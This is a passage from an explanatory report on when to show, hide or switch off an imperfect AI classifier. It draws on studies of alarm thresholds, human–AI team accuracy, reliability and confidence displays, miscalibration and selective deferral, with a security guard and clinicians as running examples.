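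A second possibility is to change the score at which the classifier raises an alarm. If s is a well-calibrated probability that an image contains a person, weighing the two costs as Gurău and colleagues did for their car makes an alarm the cheaper choice when

s > C_F / (C_F + C_M).

If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the classifier should raise an alarm at any probability above 0.10, the threshold used earlier for ovarian tumours. If it is four times as harmful, the threshold is 0.20. This calculation depends on accurate estimates of harm and well-calibrated night scores, and moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

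The best threshold for the classifier alone may also be wrong for the guard who uses it. Schuler describes an experiment by Dixon and colleagues in which people monitored a system while doing a tracking task. Those with an automated aid that was 60% reliable and prone to false alarms did worse at tracking than those with no aid. But Schuler also cites Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), in which student pilots did better with an aid that gave about four false alarms for every miss than with one that made both errors equally often. So the company would have to test a new threshold with its own guards.

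The classifier can also act as a second reader. The guard judges the image before seeing the label, so an unaided judgement is always on record. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, show how much a second opinion can add, using the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. On its own, a flag from either means a 6.5% chance of disease, but flags from both raise it to 83.1%.

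That calculation requires their errors to be independent among both the sick and the healthy. If the same shadow on a scan misleads both, their agreement is much weaker evidence. Acting only when both raise a flag would also miss about half of all cases, since the chance that both detect a case is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Acting on either flag would catch 91% of cases but produce nearly twice as many false alarms as either would alone.

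Finally, the software can show some labels and hide others. If there are only two classes, hiding all the labels for one of them doesn't help, because a guard who knew that the software showed only "no person" labels would read every blank as "person". Hiding labels by confidence or by kind of image avoids this problem. Some researchers have built software that learns when to offer people support. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites two such projects, one by Noti and Chen and one by Ma and colleagues, in which people with selective support outperformed both people alone and the AI alone.

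### Is there a minimum reliability?

According to a well-known rule of thumb, an aid is worse than none if its reliability, the share of cases it gets right, is below about 70%. The rule comes from a 2007 analysis by Wickens and Dixon. *Separation Management*, a 2012 report by Rein, Masalonis and colleagues for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes the analysis. Wickens and Dixon collected 35 comparisons between people with an imperfect aid and people without one. They scored each comparison, using values such as 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it and 0 if there was no significant difference. They then fitted a straight line relating the scores to the aids' reliability. The line crossed zero at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

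Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with 34 comparisons from 12 studies, nine of which Wickens and Dixon had also used. Instead of counting significant results, they measured the size of each effect, d, as the difference between average performance with and without the aid, divided by the standard deviation. Their line was

d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64,

which crosses zero at 65%. The confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%, and reliability explained only 24% of the variation in the effects.

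The interval is so wide because the individual results vary widely. In one flight simulation, aids with 60% reliability had effects ranging from −2.37 to +0.37. In a simple visual search task, an aid with 67% reliability had effects of about +3. All the negative effects came from two studies by the same research group, with similar tasks, and Rein and colleagues say they could not have estimated a crossover without those studies.

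The threshold formula gives a reason to expect this, because the point at which an aid starts to help depends on how well people do alone and how they respond to its errors, and both vary from task to task. The guard's threshold of 71.4% is close to the rule of thumb only because of the numbers chosen for the example. An estimate of 65% or 70% is an average over the tasks that researchers happened to study, so it may prompt a company to test an aid, but the company can't use it to decide whether to switch one off.

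The FAA wanted a minimum because it was considering whether to show air traffic controllers the warnings from a program called Conflict Probe on a second display. The program predicts, up to 20 minutes ahead, whether two aircraft will come too close. Controllers generally believed that it gave too many false alerts. Rein and colleagues found that its reliability was above their confidence interval when they credited the program with rightly ignoring a large set of aircraft pairs, and below the interval when they did not.

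The security company could inflate its classifier's accuracy in the same way by including thousands of images of an empty car park. The guard needs no help with those images, so labelling them correctly would raise *a* without making the classifier more useful.

People may also keep following an aid they would do better to ignore. Wickens and Colcombe report that this can happen once reliability drops below about 75%. One explanation, from *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), is that working out the answer takes effort. In the paper's model, a person accepts the AI's advice whenever the AI's chance of being right exceeds their own chance minus an allowance for that effort. Suppose the guard dislikes studying a dark image as much as a 12-point drop in the chance of being right. The guard will then accept every label from a classifier with an accuracy above 0.68. At night this gives a final accuracy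 of 0.70, compared with the 0.80 the guard could have achieved alone.

### People with AI, compared with each alone

Vaccaro and two colleagues at MIT published a much larger meta-analysis in 2024, covering 370 comparisons from 106 experiments. According to MIT Sloan, people and AI together did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The first finding is the relevant one for deciding whether to switch the AI off, and on average it favours keeping it on. The second is sometimes a reason to let the AI decide alone, but not a reason to leave people without its help.

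Two of MIT Sloan's examples involve AI systems of equal accuracy. The table below shows them alongside a result from *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026). In that study, people saw a language model's two most likely answers, each with an explanation, for questions on which the model had low confidence.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
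|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Questions on which the AI had low confidence | 28.4% | 37.7% | 38.3% |

People did better with the AI than without it on all three tasks, including the bird images, where the AI was less accurate than they were alone. To reach 90% accuracy on those images, they must have been right on at least about 63% of the ones the AI got wrong, even if they got all the others right. On the hotel reviews, people did better with the AI than alone, but would have done better still by accepting all its answers.

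The AI in Xu and colleagues' experiment was wrong on most questions, but people's accuracy still rose by 9.9 points overall. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points on questions it got wrong, though the smaller rise was not statistically significant. Seeing a second answer may have limited the damage from a wrong first one, so an AI that showed only one answer might have helped less.

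Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together tended to beat either alone when the people were better than the AI. Thomas Malone, one of the researchers, suggests that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. That seems to favour using the classifier at night, when the guard is more accurate than the classifier. But a guard used to the daytime labels may not adjust quickly enough after dark.

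These averages may understate what people can do with practice. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the studies in the meta-analysis. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Compared with the better of people alone and AI alone, people using AI did 0.17 standard deviations worse in experiments without feedback and 0.12 better in those with it. The difference between the two groups of experiments was uncertain, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.69, and no study had varied feedback within an experiment. Still, a company that tests new guards for one evening, without telling them which labels were wrong, could easily reject a classifier that the guards would have learned to use well.

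A good classifier can also be of little help if people don't use it. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people worked with an aid that would be right about 93% of the time if signals were present in half the cases and it favoured neither answer. The aid also showed how certain it was. People still performed poorly, close to what the least efficient models of combining two opinions predict, while pairs of people combined their judgements much more efficiently. Switching such an aid off would lose little, but getting people to use it would help more.

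### When shared evidence makes advice harmful

Amin and colleagues' framework offers an explanation for how advice can make people's decisions worse even when it contains new information. Suppose a guard sees a dark shape that might be a person, and the classifier labels the same shape "person". The guard takes the label as independent confirmation, although both judgements rest largely on the same evidence. Amin and colleagues call this mistake "correlation neglect".

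In their model, a person and an AI estimate an unknown quantity from a common pool of clues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The strength of each source is its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its errors. Let τ0 be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τH that of the person's clues and τA that of the AI's, and let T be the sum of the three. The expected squared errors are:

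- 1/(τ0 + τH) for the person alone
- 1/(τ0 + τA) for the AI alone
- 1/T + 2λτA/T² for a person who uses the AI and neglects the overlap

The last term is the penalty for shared evidence. The table shows results for an overlap of 0.67, with τ0 and τH both equal to 1. Lower numbers are better.

| Precision of the AI (τA) | Person alone | Person with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.507 | 0.667 |
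| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.482 | 0.500 |
| 1.3 | 0.500 | 0.463 | 0.435 |

With the weakest AI, the person alone does best, which Amin and colleagues call impairment. At a precision of 1.0, the combination does best (complementarity), and at 1.3, the AI alone does best (automation). A classifier that gets weaker at night could therefore improve a guard's performance during the day but worsen it at night, even if the guard always treats its labels the same way.

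The overlap determines which of these outcomes are possible. If it is below one half, even a weak AI improves the person's estimates. If it is above one half, an AI does harm until its precision exceeds (τ0 + τH)(2λ − 1), which is 0.68 in the example. If the overlap is above a second limit, 0.75 in the example, the combination is never the best choice, and the person does better alone until the AI becomes more precise than they are. A classifier that looks at the same picture as the guard probably has a high overlap. Adding a heat sensor would reduce it, and might help the guard more than improving how the classifier reads the picture.

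A person who correctly accounted for the overlap would never do worse with the AI, so the harm in this model comes entirely from correlation neglect. The prediction that automation eventually becomes the better choice also assumes that people never learn to correct for the overlap. The model covers estimates of a quantity, not choices between classes, and Amin and colleagues leave measuring the overlap in real tasks to future work. A company can't yet use the formula to decide when to switch its classifier off, but it can ask how much information its classifier uses that its guards don't have.

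### Accuracy and benefit

The guard's label doesn't affect whether a picture contains a person, but many medical models predict outcomes that doctors then try to change. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that judging these models by accuracy can lead a hospital to withdraw one that helps patients or keep one that harms them.

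Suppose a model sorts 200 untreated patients into two equal groups by their risk of a heart attack. Without treatment, 40 patients in the high-risk group and 10 in the low-risk group would have one, which gives the model an AUC of 0.70. Doctors then give the high-risk patients a drug that cuts their risk to 10%. The number of heart attacks falls from 50 to 20, but both groups now have the same rate, so the AUC falls to 0.50. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had become useless and might switch it off, although it had helped doctors prevent 30 heart attacks.

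A model can also harm patients while its measured performance improves. In an example from van Amsterdam and colleagues, a hospital reserves radiotherapy for the cancer patients who a model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have shorter expected survival, so they no longer receive radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to it, so these patients die sooner than they would have under the old policy. Their earlier deaths match the model's predictions, and its AUC rises.

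A change in AUC shows whether a model is helping patients only if we know how doctors treated them before using it. A fall in AUC means the model is helping if doctors used to treat nobody and now treat high-risk patients, but doing harm if they used to treat everyone and now treat only high-risk patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove this for a simple case, in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated all patients alike. Real hospitals are more complicated, so a hospital deciding whether to keep such a model should compare the health of patients whose doctors use it with that of similar patients whose doctors don't, ideally with random assignment.

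## Do people use reliability information well?

In the previous section's example, a warning at dusk made the classifier worth keeping on because the guard caught many more wrong labels and overruled only a few more correct ones. In experiments, reliability information often changes what people do but less often improves their results.

Reliability information is hard to use partly because an accuracy figure for a condition shows how much weight each label deserves, but not which labels are wrong. Suppose the guard thinks, from the picture alone, that there is a 30% chance it contains a person (odds of 3 to 7). By day, the classifier labels 95% of the images in each class correctly, so a "person" label is 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as likely if a person is there. Multiplying the odds by 19 raises the chance to 89%. At night, it labels 70% of each class correctly, so the factor is 0.70/0.30, or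 about 2.3, and the chance rises to only 50%. These calculations treat the guard's judgement and the label as independent, so they overstate the label's effect, because both are based on the same picture. Guards won't do this calculation, but one who uses the information well will still give the label some weight at night, though much less than by day.

### Telling people when an aid is weak

Masalonis (2003), in *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability*, studied a problem very close to the guard's. In a real-time simulation, air traffic controllers used an automated tool to help them look for aircraft conflicts. The tool was very reliable in normal traffic but less so in "Free Flight" scenarios, where certain aircraft deviated from their flight plans. Before the experiment, one group received a little training, including a warning that the tool would be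 less reliable in those scenarios.

The trained controllers trusted the tool less in Free Flight, so they had evidently understood the warning, but they performed no better overall than the untrained group. They reported more of the real conflicts but also more false ones. Masalonis calls this a shift in bias, meaning that they had become more willing to report a conflict, not better at recognising one. The shift could still be worthwhile, since a missed conflict is usually worse than a false report.

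The trained controllers were also more likely to say that they had accepted the tool's judgements without question, which was generally the right thing to do. Perhaps people who know where an aid fails feel safer relying on it elsewhere. If so, a reliability map could reduce how much the guard has to check by day, even if it didn't improve decisions at night. This result is self-reported, though, and people don't always describe their behaviour accurately.

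*Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) describes an earlier experiment in which reliability information made no detectable difference. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) had people do a tracking task, manage fuel and monitor gauges at the same time. An automated system reset gauges that showed abnormal values, and participants had to step in when it failed. The researchers told participants that the system's reliability depended on the context, and described its success rate with abnormal gauges as "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%". These participants showed no sign of better performance or better-judged trust compared with people in a previous study who had not been told this. Other differences between the two studies could have hidden a modest benefit.

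A warning about one system can also affect how people handle the others. In *The effectiveness of uncertainty communication with varied automation reliability* (Devlin, Brown and colleagues, 2022), 271 naval aviation trainees supervised several simulated drones for 42 minutes with help from three automated systems. They were not told that the systems differed in reliability. Halfway through, an alert warned them that the least reliable system might falter. They then did better with that system but worse with one of the others, and their overall performance did not improve.

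The trainees may have given one system more attention by neglecting another. Because everyone received the alert at the halfway point, practice could explain some of the improvement, but it would not explain the decline. A company that warns its guards about one camera at dusk should therefore check how well they watch the others.

### Which figure to give

A reliability map can state a classifier's performance in several ways, and people may draw quite different conclusions from them. Du and colleagues illustrate this with an airport security officer who uses an alarm to find dangerous bags. The alarm has a hit rate of 95%, which means that it sounds for 95% of the bags that contain a threat. It also stays silent for 95% of the bags that don't. One bag in 100 contains a threat. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an alarm is real is

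(0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.16.

Of 10,000 bags, 100 contain a threat, and the alarm sounds for 95 of them. It also sounds for 5% of the 9,900 harmless bags, which is 495. So only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16%, are real. The alarm stays silent for the other 9,410 bags, and only five of those contain a threat.

An officer who knows only the hit rate could easily think an alarm is 95% likely to be real. Du and colleagues give three reasons why people find the correct calculation hard. People may not know how common threats are, may ignore this even if they know it, and may confuse the probability of an alarm given a threat with the probability of a threat given an alarm. The predictive values, introduced earlier with the ovarian tumours, require no calculation.

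(Du and colleagues add that the officer needs to check only 16 bags out of every 100 that set off the alarm. But the officer can't know which 16, and would have to check all 100 to be sure of finding the threats.)

An experiment with 60 university students tested which reliability figures help most. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a crosshair while an automated detector checked four images from simulated drones and announced "Danger" if it found a person. Students could accept the detector's result or look at the images themselves, but they couldn't see both displays at once, so every check took time away from tracking. A threat appeared in 30% of the ten-second trials, but the researchers didn't tell the students this.

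Every student did 50 trials with a less reliable detector and 50 with a more reliable one. The researchers divided the students into three groups and gave each group different figures for the same two detectors. Students had to work out an example correctly before they started. The figures stayed on the screen throughout, and students got feedback after every trial. In the table, the first number in each pair is for the less reliable detector.

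| Figures given | Values | Silences accepted without checking | Total score, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall success rate | 74% / 90% | 47% / 80% | 10.58 / 12.15 |
| Predictive values | alarms right 54% / 78%; silences right 92% / 97% | 84% / 91% | 10.97 / 12.22 |
| Hit and correct-rejection rates | threats detected 87% / 93%; silent when no threat 69% / 89% | 38% / 60% | 9.93 / 11.38 |

Students who received hit and correct-rejection rates scored significantly lower than either of the other groups. They detected threats about as well as the others, but did worse at tracking because they spent so much time checking images when the detector gave no alarm. The figures made no significant difference to how much students trusted the detector, or to how often they reported a threat based on its alarm alone. All three groups checked alarms often. Some students said the tracking task was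 boring and they preferred looking at the images.

Du and colleagues judge each group by how closely its behaviour matched the predictive values. They reason that if silences are right 92% of the time, people should accept about 92% of them. This standard is questionable, because the students couldn't tell which silences were wrong. The less reliable detector was silent on 26 trials, two of which contained a threat. Finding a threat earned at most five points, so checking a silence gained less than 0.4 points on average. The best policy was therefore to check every silence if a check lost fewer tracking points than that, and to check none if it lost more. The total scores are better evidence that the predictive values helped, but students given the overall success rate scored almost as well.

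The overall rate might be a much worse guide if threats were rare. The airport alarm is right for 95% of bags, but that figure would mislead the officer about alarms as badly as the hit rate would. A map that records only accuracy has the same problem. Suppose the security classifier labels 70% of each class correctly at night, and one image in ten contains a person. Of 1,000 images, it labels 340 "person", of which 70 (21%) are correct. It labels the other 660 "no person", of which 630 (95%) are correct. A guard who knows only that the classifier is "70% accurate at night" might distrust both labels equally.

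Two experiments on combat identification support the use of predictive values. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) asked people to tell friend from foe with an aid that was always right when it identified a soldier as friendly. When it answered "unknown", the soldier could be friendly, hostile or neutral. The researchers told half of the participants how likely an "unknown" answer was to indicate a real target, which improved their trust and reliance. In a follow-up, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) compared ways of displaying this probability. People relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined the probability with the aid's answer instead of showing the two separately, and when it used a random mesh pattern instead of a pie chart.

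### Confidence that changes from case to case

An aid can also report its reliability continuously as conditions change. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested this in a flight simulator with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches. A neural network helped them detect and deal with ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the others saw continually updated information about its confidence.

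Pilots with the updated information had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice if that response didn't work. This experiment gives some of the clearest evidence of a practical benefit among those described here, because it measured how well people flew as well as what they thought of the aid. The pilots were experienced and could see how the aircraft responded, so they had other evidence when the aid's confidence was low.

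People without such evidence may gain much less. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people recruited online to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts such as age and occupation. In half of the experimental groups, participants saw the AI's prediction after making their own and could switch to it if they disagreed. Some participants also saw the AI's confidence, expressed as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people. Each participant did 20 practice cases with feedback and 40 test cases, spread evenly across confidence levels from 50% to 100%.

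When people weren't shown the AI's confidence, they switched to its answer about equally often at every confidence level. When they were shown it, they switched much more often if it was above 80%. Their trust was better calibrated by this measure, but their final answers were no more accurate.

The AI was right on 75% of test cases and people working alone on 65%. People were less accurate than the AI at every level of confidence. A participant who rejected a doubtful prediction had nothing better to replace it with, because cases that were hard for the AI were generally hard for people too.

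Zhang and colleagues also showed nine other people how much each fact had contributed to the AI's prediction. Unlike the confidence figures, these explanations did not help people follow the AI more often when it was more likely to be right. Nine people is a very small sample, but the result fits the earlier concern that an explanation can look convincing even when the prediction is wrong.

### When the confidence figures are wrong

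Reported confidence can mislead people if it is badly calibrated. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify the city in a photograph from three choices. After choosing, participants saw an AI's suggestion and its confidence, and could change their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

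| AI's average confidence | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy from the advice (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 |
| 70% | 57% | 11.9 |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 |

When an AI's confidence was ten points too high or too low, people lost about 40% or more of the benefit of its advice. They followed more of the overconfident AI's mistakes and rejected more of the underconfident AI's correct suggestions. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that its confidence was too high, and only 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised that it was too low.

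Li and colleagues then repeated the experiment with another 126 people. This time, they told participants whether the confidence figures were too high or too low, gave feedback on each practice photograph, and summarised the AI's performance after the practice. About three quarters of those with a badly calibrated AI now recognised the problem. People with the overconfident AI followed fewer of its mistakes, but they also rejected more of its correct suggestions, and their final accuracy did not significantly improve. They had lost trust in the AI's answers as well as its confidence figures, even though the answers were as accurate as before.

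The experiment tested the measures together, so it doesn't show whether the warning or the feedback caused the loss of trust. Either way, a company should be careful with a warning such as "confidence scores are too high at night", because guards might conclude that the labels themselves are worthless.

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, by Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), seems at first to contradict these results. In one experiment, 150 people saw forecasts of the chance of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people decided whether to approve loans after seeing the predicted chance of repayment. Each person saw 20 predictions. For some groups, the researchers corrected the probabilities, which reduced the average calibration error from 8.9 to 0.8 percentage points for rain and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans. The correction had no notable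 effect on people's trust or on the correlation between the predictions and their decisions.

An average error of nine points would be hard to notice in 20 forecasts. The choice of measure matters even more. If a model overstates every probability by ten points and people raise all their ratings in response, the correlation between the probabilities and the ratings stays the same. Li and colleagues could detect this kind of harm because they measured how many correct answers people gave.

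Nizri and colleagues did increase the correlation by making a further change to the calibrated probabilities. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh risks, people treat a high probability as lower than it is and a low one as higher. A standard formula for the weight that people give to a stated probability p is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

The researchers used γ = 0.71, an estimate for people in the United States. With this value, people give a stated probability of 90% a weight of 79% and one of 10% a weight of 17%. The software exaggerated the probabilities with an approximate inverse of the formula, so that people would act as if they had understood the original ones. Their decisions then followed the predictions more closely in both experiments.

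People can follow predictions closely and still decide badly, especially if the predictions are poor. The altered figures are also no longer the probabilities they appear to be. An operator who wanted to switch off a classifier whenever its chance of being right fell below 75% would need the true probability, not a figure adjusted to influence how people feel about it.

### Teaching by example and by experience

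Besides giving people a map of where a classifier fails, another way to teach them is to show them examples. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 418 people in the UK. Participants judged an AI's predictions about 15 skin lesions. For each lesion, they saw a melanoma score, a reliability score for how familiar the image was to the model, and a map of the image areas that had influenced the prediction.

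Before they began, the participants received one of five introductions. One contained no examples, and three showed confident predictions, unconfident predictions, or one of each. The fifth also showed one of each, and warned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's prediction for the same lesion. Participants then rated how much they trusted each prediction and how accurate they thought it was. The researchers compared the ratings with six measures of the AI's performance, including its overall accuracy and its recall on the cases each person saw.

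Whether the examples showed confident or unconfident predictions made no difference to how well the ratings matched the AI's performance. The introduction with the limitation made a difference compared with the one that had no examples, but only on some of the six measures, and it had no consistent advantage over the introductions that had examples but no limitation. The limitation was also hard to use. Participants looking at a lesion could not tell whether a slight rotation would have reversed the prediction, so they had reason to be more cautious in general but could not identify the cases that needed caution. Warnings such as "less reliable in Free Flight" or "less reliable at night" are much easier to act on.

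Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction they received. The set of 15 cases a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in how far their trust ratings were from the AI's performance, while the introduction explained about 3%. But much of the 31% could arise without the cases affecting anyone's ratings. If everyone rated every prediction at 70%, their ratings would be closer to the AI's performance on a set where it was right 70% of the time than on one where it was right 50% of the time. The set of cases explained about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, and the introduction explained about 5%.

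They also found no evidence that people's trust became better calibrated over the 15 cases. This is less surprising given that participants never learned which predictions were correct. Berger and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, found evidence that people may need such feedback to learn to use an AI well.

In decision research, people who learn a probability from a description tend to choose differently from those who learn it from experience. Chen, Xiong and colleagues, in *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust*, apply this idea to warnings about phishing (fraudulent messages that try to steal information). They point out that most researchers have let participants discover an aid's reliability by using it, although in practice someone could tell users the figure.

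A standard model of learning from experience, called the delta rule, shows why being told the figure could help. After each case, a person adjusts their estimate of the aid's reliability:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate),

where the result is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and the learning rate α sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the guard's estimate is 95% at dusk and the classifier's accuracy drops to 70%. If α is 0.1, the estimate will on average be within five points of the truth after 16 images. But it will keep jumping around, with a standard deviation of about ten points, because each new result counts for so much. If α is 0.02, the estimate is steadier, with a standard deviation of about five points, but it takes about 80 images to adjust, which is 40% of the guard's night. And the guard can learn at all only by finding out whether each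 label was right. A map provides the figure before the first night image arrives.

But people may stop believing the map. Nizri and colleagues cite a study by Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), which found that stated accuracy and observed accuracy each affected people's trust more than the confidence attached to each prediction. Ventura and colleagues add that observed accuracy often outweighs the stated figure. A classifier that is right 70% of the time will get its first five labels right on about one night in six, and a guard who sees this may decide the map is wrong. A company could reduce this risk by showing the guard a longer record of results alongside the map.

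### Why the experiments disagree

Du and colleagues suggest that the format of the information explains many of the mixed results. They find that in earlier experiments, telling people overall success rates or predictive values generally helped, while telling them hit rates did not. Walliser and colleagues (2016), for example, had people work with four simulated drones that identified targets as enemy or friendly. Those who knew how often the identifications were correct used a better strategy and performed better.

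Format cannot be the whole explanation. In another experiment that Du and colleagues describe, Fletcher and colleagues (2017) showed people simulated sonar signals, with rings indicating how likely each one was to be a target. The rings gave the same kind of probability as a predictive value, but they did not improve people's overall ability to tell targets from noise. The evidence against hit rates is also more limited than it looks, because it comes mainly from Bagheri and Jamieson's comparison between two studies and from Du and colleagues' own experiment.

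Experiments also differ in how good people are at the task compared with the aid. Zhang and colleagues discuss a study by Lai and Tan in which people tried to detect deceptive text. The AI was 87% accurate and people alone 51%, barely better than guessing. Every kind of information the researchers added made people accept more of the AI's answers, including its wrong ones. Their accuracy still rose, because the AI was much more accurate than they were. The same reaction would be harmful at night, when the guard is more accurate than the classifier. If people give good advice too little weight, exaggerating its quality can correct their mistake. This may explain a result that Nizri and colleagues cite from Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), who found that exaggerating an AI's confidence could improve people's decisions.

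Workload affects where any benefit appears. Du and colleagues' students tracked better when given the predictive values but did not find more threats. If the researchers had measured only detection, they would have concluded that the values made no difference. Measuring only one task can also overstate a benefit. Someone who measured only how Devlin and colleagues' trainees performed with the system named in the alert would have called the warning a success.

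Trust and behaviour don't always change together. Masalonis's warning reduced trust without improving overall performance, while Du and colleagues' figures changed what students did without significantly changing their trust. In Masalonis's experiment, people who trusted the tool more were more likely to accept its judgements without question, but only if they had not received the training. Ventura and colleagues measured only ratings, so their results don't show whether anyone would have decided differently about a skin lesion. For a company choosing between a map and a switch, the number of correct decisions matters more than how guards rate the classifier.

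### Letting people decide whether to use the aid

None of these experiments gave people a map of several conditions and let them switch the classifier off for an entire condition. Two of them offered a similar choice. In a study by Dzindolet and colleagues (2002), which Du and colleagues summarise, people looked for a camouflaged soldier in 200 slides with the help of an aid. The researchers then told half of them how many errors the aid had made, and asked everyone whether they wanted to rely on it for ten slides chosen at random from the 200. People who knew the number of errors rated the aid more favourably. But the number covered all the slides together, so it gave them no reason to use the aid for some kinds of slide and not others.

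In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, half of the participants did not see the AI's predictions in the 40 test cases. They made their own prediction in each case, then decided whether to let the AI's answer replace it. Those who knew how often the AI was right on similar cases handed over more decisions when that figure was high. People can therefore use reliability information to decide whether to use an AI before they see its output, when automation bias cannot yet influence them.

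The experiment doesn't show whether participants would switch off an AI when they should, because the AI was more accurate than people at every level of confidence, so handing over every decision would have worked best. Keeping a decision also took no extra work, since participants had already made their own prediction, whereas a guard who switches off the classifier has 200 images left to examine. A more useful test would include some conditions where people do better with the classifier and some where they do better without it, and would make them do the work themselves whenever they switched it off.

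## What happens to people's decisions when the classifier is withheld?

The threshold for switching a classifier off uses the human-alone baseline, so it assumes that guards whose classifier is off at night work as well as guards who never had one. Researchers who simulate abstaining systems usually make the same assumption when they collect people's unaided decisions and count them as the result for cases where the software would have hidden its output. The assumption could fail immediately if people infer something from the missing output, or gradually if months of using the classifier change how they work without it.

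### Clinicians whose AI abstained

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. Each clinician read nine descriptions of real hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, a severe breathing problem, and chose treatments. The common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and a patient can have any combination of them. Each cause has its own standard treatment, so clinicians made three yes-or-no decisions for each patient.

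The clinicians treated the first three patients without AI. For the other six, they had a model that scored each cause from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. For the remaining 134, the software hid the scores most likely to mislead them and displayed "the model defers to you". Before going on, these clinicians had to confirm that the model might or might not have rated a deferred condition as likely, and that they should decide for themselves. Three of the six patients had at least one hidden score.

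A real abstaining system has to predict which of its outputs are wrong. Jabbour and colleagues instead used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, so about 90% of the hidden predictions were wrong. This let them study how people respond to abstention without software abstaining on the wrong cases. The table covers only decisions about causes for which the software hid the score, or would have hidden it.

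| | No AI | All scores shown | Misleading scores hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians left out | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the scores brought unneeded treatments back to about the level without AI. But clinicians still left out 42% of needed treatments, about as many as when they saw the misleading scores and significantly more than the 31% they left out without AI. A simulation that used their unaided decisions would not have shown this increase. Jabbour and colleagues warn that undertreatment may harm these patients more than overtreatment.

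Overall accuracy recovered five of the 12 points lost to the misleading scores. The remaining seven-point gap was not statistically significant, and the researchers compared each group only with the no-AI cases, so they did not test whether the five-point recovery could be due to chance. Another weakness is that everyone treated the patients without AI first, so tiredness may have contributed to the later errors. The researchers could have measured this effect with a third group that treated all nine patients without AI.

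Experience with such tools may help. The share of needed treatments left out was 13 percentage points higher with hidden scores than without AI among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice, but only two points higher among the 78 who had. However, the experienced group was older and included more men and physicians, and the study was too small to test differences between subgroups.

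### How a missing output can act as evidence

A blank is evidence about a case if the software abstains more often for one class than for the other. As with a label, the guard should multiply the odds that a person is there by how many times as likely a blank is when someone is there as when no one is. If the software abstains on 20% of images with a person and 10% of images without one, a blank doubles the odds, so a guard who thought there was a 30% chance of a person should raise it to 46%. A guard who takes the blank to mean that the software found nothing will lower the estimate instead, and may let an intruder pass.

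Jabbour and colleagues suspect that some clinicians took a deferral to mean that the patient did not have the condition, even though the clinicians had confirmed that it did not mean this. That would explain why they left out needed treatments. But it should also have led them to give fewer unneeded treatments, and the share of unneeded treatments did not fall. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall, so the explanation remains possible but unproven.

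Their other explanation involves the scores that stayed on the screen, since the software still showed 41 of the 69 predictions for the patients with hidden scores. A clinician who saw a high score for heart failure might have thought of it more readily than pneumonia, and stopped looking once heart failure seemed to explain the symptoms. This could happen only because the software hid some of a patient's scores and showed others. In an earlier wildlife conservation experiment by Bondi and colleagues (2022), people saw either all of the AI's output or none of it, and deferral did reduce the harm from inaccurate AI.

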